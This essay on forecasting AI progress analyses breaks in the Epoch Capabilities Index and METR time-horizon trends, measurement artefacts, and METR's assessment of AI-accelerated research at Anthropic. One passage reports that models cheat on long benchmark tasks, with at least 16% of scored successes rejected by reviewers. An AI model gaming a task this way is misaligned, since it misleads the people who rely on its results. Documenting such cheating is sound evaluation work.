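Suppose a score with no noise rises 6.4 points a year for 18 months, jumps 4.7 points, then rises 14.2 points a year for another 15 months. These are the rates and the jump from Epoch's two lines. With one observation a quarter, the best-fitting bend falls about five months before the jump. A forecaster could therefore find a bend in April even if the whole change had happened in September. This would explain the date of the bend, but not why the non-reasoning models improved faster.

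Another reply is that developers may have used reinforcement learning on programming problems before they released models that reason at length. Forecasters who suspect this cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering. In the older METR estimates that Epoch AI republished, its October 2024 version has a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. These horizons fit the explanation, but better training data for programming could also have produced them.

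The remaining reply is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, which made the next year look slow. While the record score stayed the same, other developers were catching up quickly. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 less than eight months later, a rate of 11 points a year. Anthropic's rate was 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its non-reasoning models improved at nearly the same pace before and after the supposed break. Claude 2's score has an interval from 113 to 124, so the earlier rate is approximate.

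This is the best explanation for the apparent speed-up among non-reasoning models. Under it, reasoning models still show a jump in level, but their rate of improvement rises from around 11 points a year to 14, which is less than the apparent doubling in the frontier series.

### Other causes, and whether the faster rate will last

Some other proposed causes fit the dates worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences between answers, came too early, because OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. AI help with AI research probably came too late. Critics of that explanation argue that coding tools good enough to speed up researchers arrived at least 18 months after the break. More careful selection of training data, including more software engineering data, could have contributed at about the right time, but developers publish too little about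 their data for others to test this.

The cause of a break affects the forecast because some methods are easy to scale up only at first. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing budgets.

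If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise total training compute by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Developers may already have passed through much of the phase in which reinforcement learning needed little compute relative to pre-training. In notes on training compute, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10% of pre-training compute for o3, released in April 2025. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 three months later implied 100%. If other developers were close behind, growth should have begun to slow by 2026, but the ECI frontier stayed close to its 14-point trend up to June. This is some evidence against an early slowdown, but a later one is still possible because rising compute requirements may take time to limit progress.

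### How new tasks changed METR's trend

Changes in measurement can produce part of a break on their own. METR's January 2026 update shows how large that part can be, because it changed the tasks but not the models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The main reason is that older models did worse on the new suite.

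| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the November version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, so the average doubling time between the two models fell from 147 days to 116. Almost 90% of that change came from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which was more than two years old. A forecaster who looked only at the newest models would have missed most of the reason for the faster trend.

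METR switched evaluation software at the same time, which could have been a second cause. To separate the two, METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems and got nearly identical horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. On the old tasks, two of five models did significantly better with the old software, but METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

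METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. That makes 89 days a better estimate for the kind of work METR now wants to measure, but not evidence that progress sped up by a further fifth. The acceleration appears on both suites, so it doesn't depend on the change of tasks.

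### What the March 2026 correction did

The March correction dealt with the error that had made METR's fitted curves too shallow. The fitting procedure was meant to find the curve that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Instead, it maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the steepness of the curve, so the second term penalised steep curves.

The penalty flattens a model's fitted success curve. How this changes the model's horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, depends on where most of the tasks lie. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so most of its results are on tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those results lengthens the horizon because it falls to 50% more gradually. For a weak model, most of the results are failures on tasks longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve shortens the horizon. METR removed the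 penalty on 3 March.

The correction hardly changed the long-run rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 in METR's current fit, with an interval of 104 to 158, compared with 131 before the correction. Poleg gives the same 129 days from METR's results file, and 188 days for the whole record. The file also includes models released after January, which probably offset the lower horizons of the others. The error did matter for anyone inferring an acceleration from the last two or three models.

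### The ceiling of the suite

The suite also has the fewest useful tasks for measuring those last few models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in METR's data took between one and four hours, the range that determined the best models' horizons during 2025. The January update doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

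When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls below 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was about 14.5 hours before it was corrected, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

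The choice of curve matters almost as much. METR tried several alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6, and the resulting estimates of its 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5. The curve that best predicted results on held-out task families used one slope for all models. It gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12, which puts the model only slightly above the seven-month trend.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can take several weeks away from their jobs. A longer task also gives a model more opportunity to cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

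The ceiling casts doubt on accelerations that depend on models from late 2025 onwards. It matters little for the 2024 break, when the best models' horizons were well under an hour. But METR's scale may be uneven in the range that frontier models crossed that year. Fithian estimates that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so steady progress could have looked like a burst. An uneven scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023, when the record horizon didn't rise for months.

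### A scale without a natural unit

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* details a more basic problem with the ECI. A claim that progress sped up assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of capability. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody has shown that equal rises in the ECI represent equal gains in capability. Benchmark results are good evidence that one model is better than another but much weaker evidence of how much better.

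The sizes of the gaps depend largely on the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Another curve would give different gaps, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the curves. In the paper behind the index, an S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8%.

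A small example shows why this matters for a break. Suppose five models, released a year apart, have the scores in the middle column. A forecaster then leaves scores up to 126 alone and shrinks everything above that:

new score = 126 + (8/15) × (old score − 126)

| Year | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 118 | 118 |
| 2 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 141 | 134 |
| 4 | 156 | 142 |

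The original scores rise by 8 points a year and then by 15, much like the bend in the ECI, while the rescaled scores rise by 8 points a year throughout. The models are in the same order in both columns, so the order alone gives no reason to prefer either column. Applying the formula in reverse would create a bend in a straight series.

METR measures horizons in minutes of human work, but forecasters still choose the scale on which to plot them. On a linear scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes after the correction) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719) is larger than all the progress before it. *General capability* considers that implausible as a statement about capability, and argues that a logarithmic scale is a natural choice because the time people need tends to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. This argument supports the usual logarithmic plot but doesn't prove that each doubling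 represents an equal gain in capability.

The objection is strongest against precise claims, such as a speed-up of 1.85 times. A rescaling can remove a bend completely only if it has its own bend at exactly the score where the trend bends, and a critic should be able to explain why the scale would change there. *General capability* accepts that replacing one standard curve with another would leave the broad shape of the ECI chart much the same. Assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope, could distort the chart more.

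### A possible shared artefact

*General capability* proposes a reason the scale may have changed in 2024. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. Adding them could weight the index towards what the new models do best, and some of the extra score would then look like faster general progress.

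Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have steeper slopes than earlier benchmarks, by a factor of about 1.5 on average, or 2 without the adjustment that pulls the estimated slopes towards zero. A steeper slope means the same difference in capability produces a larger difference in score.

METR's suite has a similar change in task type. Its shortest tasks consist of a single step, while most of the others need many. Suppose a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like an acceleration as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. In METR's data, the share of tasks solved starts to grow faster once it reaches about 25%, close to where the short tasks run out.

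If both accounts are right, the index and the time horizon accelerated in the same year for the same reason, so their agreement adds little evidence. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which also fits this explanation, because it is a single benchmark that didn't gain new kinds of tasks in 2024.

*General capability* acknowledges that the evidence is suggestive at best. The index could still measure capability correctly even if newer benchmarks are sharper, since its formula has a separate slope for each benchmark. Older benchmarks might also seem less sharp only because most tested models score near their ceilings. METR found that dropping the single-step tasks from its suite changed horizons by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling. But that analysis concentrated on recent models, and the seam would matter most for models of GPT-4's generation.

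### Checks a forecaster can run

When developers reach the same score at different times, it should be possible to distinguish a distorted scale from a new training method. If points above about 127 on the ECI are too easy to gain, every developer's progress should appear to speed up after its models pass that score.

The early data don't show this. Anthropic's rate was about the same on either side of it. Meta's best models gained 13.7 points a year from the first LLaMA in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which scored 129, and then 5.8 points a year up to Llama 4 in April 2025. These series are short and their early scores are uncertain, but they make it unlikely that a simple stretch of the scale caused the bend. They can't rule out a tilt towards reasoning, which would mainly raise the scores of reasoning models.

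Holding the tasks fixed is a more direct test. A forecaster can refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, or compare old and new models on the same set of tasks. If the break disappears, the new tasks probably caused it. *General capability* did not refit the ECI in this way because the data are already sparse, and the smaller sample could be too noisy to show a break.

A fixed set of tasks eventually saturates, so a long series needs more than one set, with enough models tested on successive sets to connect them. Those tests have to be run while the older models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

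A break is more convincing when it also appears on measures that share few tasks with the original and draw on different skills. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Shorter horizons don't show that progress is slower, since they can still double quickly. But with a gap this large, a forecaster needs a separate trend for visual computer use before assuming that it also sped up in 2024. Independent measures also matter for the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic since October 2025 because, as Globaia points out, the benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

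The hardest check to run uses tasks that a program can't grade. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up may have been smaller on such tasks. Work that depends on other people, changing goals or taste needs human judges, who cost more than automated grading and often disagree.

Studies of people using AI at work avoid some of these problems because they measure a result that someone wants. For this reason, *General capability* calls economic measures the least bad summary of progress. It reports that METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' speed ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while the best time horizon rose from about one hour to five. People take time to adopt new tools, which could hide a real acceleration in such data for a year or more. The absence of a break in the data is therefore weak evidence against a break in capability, but much better evidence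 against assuming that useful work will speed up at the same rate as benchmark scores.

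## Recognising a new acceleration early

The usual tests for a break can't detect a change in the newest few models, because they need several points on each side of it. But the newest models matter most to a forecaster deciding which trend to extend. The forecaster has to either accept a less reliable answer now or wait for more models to be released.

### False alarms and delay

A forecaster could extend the current trend and raise an alarm when a new record is too far above it. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and its 90% prediction interval for early September 2026 reached 5.5 points above the line. If the pace doubled, the frontier would rise above the line by about 1.2 points a month and take almost five months to reach the top of that interval.

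A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table assumes eight records a year, with independent and normally distributed errors. The delay is the time the new trend takes to reach the threshold.

| Raise an alarm when a record is above the | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Delay if the pace doubles | Delay if it rises 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 90% | 2 months | 5 months |
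| 90% interval | 34% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 99% interval | 4% | 7 months | 18 months |

Measuring the new rate takes longer than noticing a change. In the test from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the reasoning line's typical error was 1.2 points. With that much scatter and a record every six or seven weeks, a slope fitted to two records has a standard error of about 14 points a year, as large as the effect of a doubling. The standard error falls to about 4 points a year with four records and about 1.5 with eight. A forecaster therefore knows very little about the new rate after three months but has a fairly good estimate after a year.

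Waiting does little harm at first, because the old and new trends have barely separated. Forecasters can also report a possible change before they rely on it. METR did this in its original time-horizon report, which said that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to between three and five in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported that estimate. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 on its new tasks, just under the three-month end of that range.

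### How quickly a doubling shows up in simulated data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested whether an acceleration can be detected early, using artificial data in which its true date is known. Epoch simulated models whose capability rose linearly and then suddenly sped up, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. It then generated the models' scores on these benchmarks, with random noise added.

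The detector used only the scores. It estimated each model's capability from them, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. It divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it and reported an acceleration if the ratio exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise, detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

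The detector was quick partly because it raised many false alarms. When Epoch ran it on data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The probability that an alarm is real is

P = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the probability of an acceleration before the alarm and f is the false-alarm rate. The formula assumes that the detector never misses a real acceleration. A forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance of a doubling should raise it to only 23% after an alarm from the average detector. With the best false-alarm rate in the experiment, the answer is 44%. Epoch recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof of one.

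Epoch then ran the detector on real scores. The best-fitting bend was in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, on the paper's original scale. The ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have reported an acceleration even with more than a year of data after the bend.

The near miss comes from using a threshold of 2. If the pace exactly doubles, an unbiased estimate of the ratio of the new pace to the old will be below 2 about half the time, however much data the forecaster collects. An estimate of 1.95 is almost as strong evidence of a speed-up as 2.05, so it is better to report the estimate and its interval than a yes or no.

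### Combining several indicators

A forecaster can reduce both false alarms and delay by checking measures with different sources of error. Todd tried this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026). Anthropic had by then announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6.

On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index included more programming and long, multi-step tasks. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's past trend but not the field's.

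METR's time horizons couldn't settle the matter, because METR could confirm only that Mythos's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Todd used the relationship between the two measures to predict a horizon of about 40 hours, and *Over eight months of progress in two* had inferred 87 hours from the same jump.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. For example, suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold. Total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays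 the same.

Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips, which should rise if each chip can do more valuable work. The price had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in the previous four months. That rise could have been the start of a trend or the result of a brief surge in demand for Anthropic's programming tools.

The remaining indicator was how much AI helped researchers. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6 times. Research also needs computing power, so Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the jump.

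Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and that chance, catching up or an unusually large training run were more likely explanations for Mythos than AI-assisted research. Todd suggested watching whether the next big releases were above the ECI trend. The later public scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were both within a point of the trend, which supports Todd's caution.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

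Much stronger evidence of an acceleration came from inside Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR dated the change to October 2025, seven months before Todd's essay.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi quotes the report's list of what they could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different areas of training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, internal surveys and records of AI spending. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

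Unreleased models are important because their results shorten the delay in recognising an acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three recent ones (Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October 2026. A forecaster who waits for public releases might not see such scores for months.

Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

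METR's overall judgement was similar but less precise. It estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The range is wider because it accounts for doubts that a statistical interval leaves out, such as whether the index measures the right abilities. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had doubts because research usually brings diminishing returns, and a marked acceleration would therefore probably require a large increase in something other than compute (passage translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, though they still disagreed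 among themselves.

### The case that AI caused it

AI-assisted research could explain the acceleration, but METR first had to consider compute. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but its compute had already been growing before October 2025 and had contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Compute could have caused the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and said it was confident that compute was not the cause.

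CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR estimated AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that the number was uncertain. If this means 80% of the extra speed from a doubling, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Rodriguez, who hosted an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the report, describes some of what remains. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. Researchers also said they could try many more ideas, with one saying people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

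The timing is weaker evidence for AI assistance as the cause than it appears. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising. If AI assistance were the only cause, progress should have sped up gradually over 2026 instead of sharply in October 2025. The October acceleration may therefore reflect a change in Anthropic's training methods, with AI assistance sustaining and increasing the pace later.

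Staff surveys add little evidence of an acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and question framing.

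Code output is easier to count. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this number into several standard economic models and found in all of them that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

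Doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress. Todd reports Anthropic's estimate that making researchers four times as productive would less than double the overall pace, because experiments still need compute. Kwa's result therefore supports a substantial contribution from AI, but it would explain most of a doubling in pace only if the true gain were well above his lower bound.

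### Was October 2025 really a turning point?

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes the possibility of no change. But if METR chose October 2025 as the break date because the scores turned upwards there, an interval that treats the date as fixed is too narrow. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, in Anthropic's data, moving the dividing point by one model more than doubled the estimated speed-up.

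By October, METR had more data from after the break, which should make the result less sensitive to the break date. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and that nearly every version gave about a twofold speed-up. TasteVal's break in December 2025 is also close to METR's date, though only one of TasteVal's two measures shows the break.

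The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection, accepting the scores but not the steeper slope. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally give a one-off jump in capability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times.

The size of this correction is plausible. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. If Mythos brought six months of progress in two months, the excess was four months, or a third of a year's progress at the old pace. A jump in the middle of a one-year window adds 1.5 times its size to the fitted yearly rate, so this one adds half the old rate, which is the difference between 1.4 and 1.9.

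METR's finding on compute doesn't completely rule this out, because a company's total training compute can grow steadily while one model receives an unusually large share of it.

The estimated speed-up rose when newer models were included, which is evidence against a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. If that had happened, newer models should have lowered the estimate, because the jump would matter less in a longer window. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models make that reading untenable. Part of the gain could still have come from a one-off jump, though.

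Including internal models can also make the slope too steep if a forecaster dates them by the end of training but dates public models by release. Developers finish training a model some time before releasing it, so the newest points appear too early relative to the others. With a two-month gap, for example, 14 months of progress would look like 12, and a true speed-up of 1.6 times would appear as 1.9. Forecasters can avoid this by dating every model by the end of its training.

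The baseline is another possible source of error. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. Epoch's public scores show how much catching up could contribute. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7, and Anthropic's best model had 134.3. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record with 162.5. Over those 18 months the frontier rose by 19.8 points and Anthropic's best score by 28.2, which is 1.4 times as much, because Anthropic started behind.

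Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. But the continued fast growth of the three recent internal models is hard to explain as catching up, because they finished training after Anthropic had already taken the public record. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

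METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates rose further in recent months, according to uncutnews.ch, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. In mathematics, for example, scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The estimate could also be too high, because the index draws on tasks that a program can check, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

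### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

That evidence could be strong, but nobody outside the two organisations can test it. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. METR acknowledges that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

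In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions as protecting commercial information and avoiding showing other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. The report will be most useful if it includes dated scores for every model, since outsiders could then test the break date, the Mythos jump and the treatment of internal models.

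Anthropic's earlier statements show again how much can depend on a threshold. The company's policy is to take extra safety measures once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That estimate is uncertain by several tenths in either direction, so the true figure could be above or below 2. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

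### One company and the whole field

If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, Epoch's public index should show it. A line fitted to the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5, all released before then, reaches about 165 in early September 2026. A doubling from the start of October 2025 would add another 14 points a year, bringing the frontier to about 178. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the original line.

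That is strong evidence against a doubling across the field, at least for public models on Epoch's benchmarks, but much weaker evidence against a small acceleration. A speed-up of 1.3 times would have put the frontier at about 169, inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that date.

Anthropic could still have doubled its own pace. It spent part of the period catching up with the frontier other companies had set, and its most capable models were not public. Its experience also isn't representative of the field. Other developers may use AI less in their research, or may have gained from it at a different time, as they did with reasoning models. METR examined only Anthropic, so a forecast for the whole industry needs similar evidence from Anthropic's competitors.

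Public scores can eventually test METR's finding. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best models improved by about 12 points a year in 2024, so twice that pace would be 24 points a year, 10 more than the current frontier trend. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on that trend in June 2026. If Anthropic keeps up the faster pace and releases its best models promptly, its scores should be about 10 points above the trend by June 2027, far more than ordinary noise would explain. If they are still close to the trend, either the company has held back its best models or more of the apparent acceleration came from catching up, the Mythos jump or the way internal models were dated.

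## Turning a fitted trend into a capability forecast

Once a forecaster has a rate of progress, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate when the trend would reach a chosen level of capability. Estimating how wrong that date could be is harder, because the trend may break again and the benchmark may not represent the work people care about.

### When the time horizon reaches one month

For an exponential trend, the date comes from

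date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

A common target is 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching the target of 10,020 minutes therefore requires log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97 doublings. The table applies the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026. Its last column is for 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at that success rate are about five times shorter than at 50%, which adds another 2.3 doublings.

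| Doubling time | Fitting window | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | Late July 2028 | October 2029 |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023 | Early September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | Early February 2027 | September 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by almost 18 months. The starting horizon matters less, since an error of a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time. Across METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, the middle projection ranges from April 2027 to January 2028.

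Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of projection in 2025 and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model they had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. Reaching one month would take another 7.6 doublings, which at seven months each gives a date around August 2029. The top row of the table uses nearly the same doubling time but gives a date a year earlier, mainly because Claude Opus 4.5 was so far above the earlier trend. A seven-month doubling time from 50 minutes implied a horizon of about two hours by November 2025, and the model reached more than five hours.

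A forecaster must therefore choose between starting from the newest record and starting from the fitted line. The first choice treats the record's whole lead over the trend as lasting progress, while the second treats it as noise. Claude Mythos Preview supports the first choice so far. Its time horizon reached at least 16 hours in April 2026, 3.4 doublings short of the one-month target. Even at 196.5 days per doubling, a projection from 16 hours reaches one month in early 2028, several months before the date in the table. At 88.6 days per doubling, the projected date is still early 2027, because the horizon had grown at about that pace in the meantime.

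### When the ECI reaches 200

The ECI rises linearly, so the time needed to reach a given score is the number of points remaining divided by the slope of the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, which leaves 37.5 points to reach 200.

| Points a year | Source of the rate | Date of a score of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Straight from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | October 2029 |
| 14.2 | Epoch AI's line through reasoning models | January 2029 |
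| 16.4 | OpenAI's own version of the index, since August 2025 | September 2028 |
| 27 | Hypothetical, 1.9 times the reasoning rate | October 2027 |

The 16.4-point rate comes from OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research, as described in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's index may use a slightly different scale from Epoch's, so the September 2028 date is only a rough comparison.

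The last row assumes that the whole frontier speeds up as much as METR estimated Anthropic had. For now, GPT-6 Astra's score is evidence against that. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could keep up such a pace. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on spending continuing to grow that quickly.

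Epoch's rough conversion, in which 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, gives some idea of what a score of 200 would mean. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 214 minutes. Another 50 points would be ten doublings, giving a horizon of about 3,650 hours, or 22 months of work. This figure is only an illustration, because no model used to estimate the conversion came close to that level.

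The conversion is more useful over a shorter distance. A one-month horizon corresponds to a score of about 178 if the forecaster starts from GPT-5, or 175 from Claude Opus 4.5. At 14.2 points a year, the frontier would reach those scores between April and July 2027, which falls between the two faster projections from METR's data. The rates also agree, since 14.2 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or one every 129 days, though the two series share many models.

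### What a prediction interval includes

A projected date is incomplete without a range. For a least-squares line, the standard range for one new observation is

prediction ± k·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here, s is the typical distance of past models from the line, n is the number of models, t is the date of the forecast and t̄ is the average release date. The multiplier k depends on n and on how much certainty the forecaster wants. The 1 under the square root accounts for how far the new model may fall from the line. The other two terms account for error in the line, and the last one grows as t moves away from t̄.

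For Epoch's 13 reasoning models, s is about 1.2 points, and k is 1.8 for a 90% interval. The formula gives 165.3 plus or minus 2.4 points for 3 September 2026.

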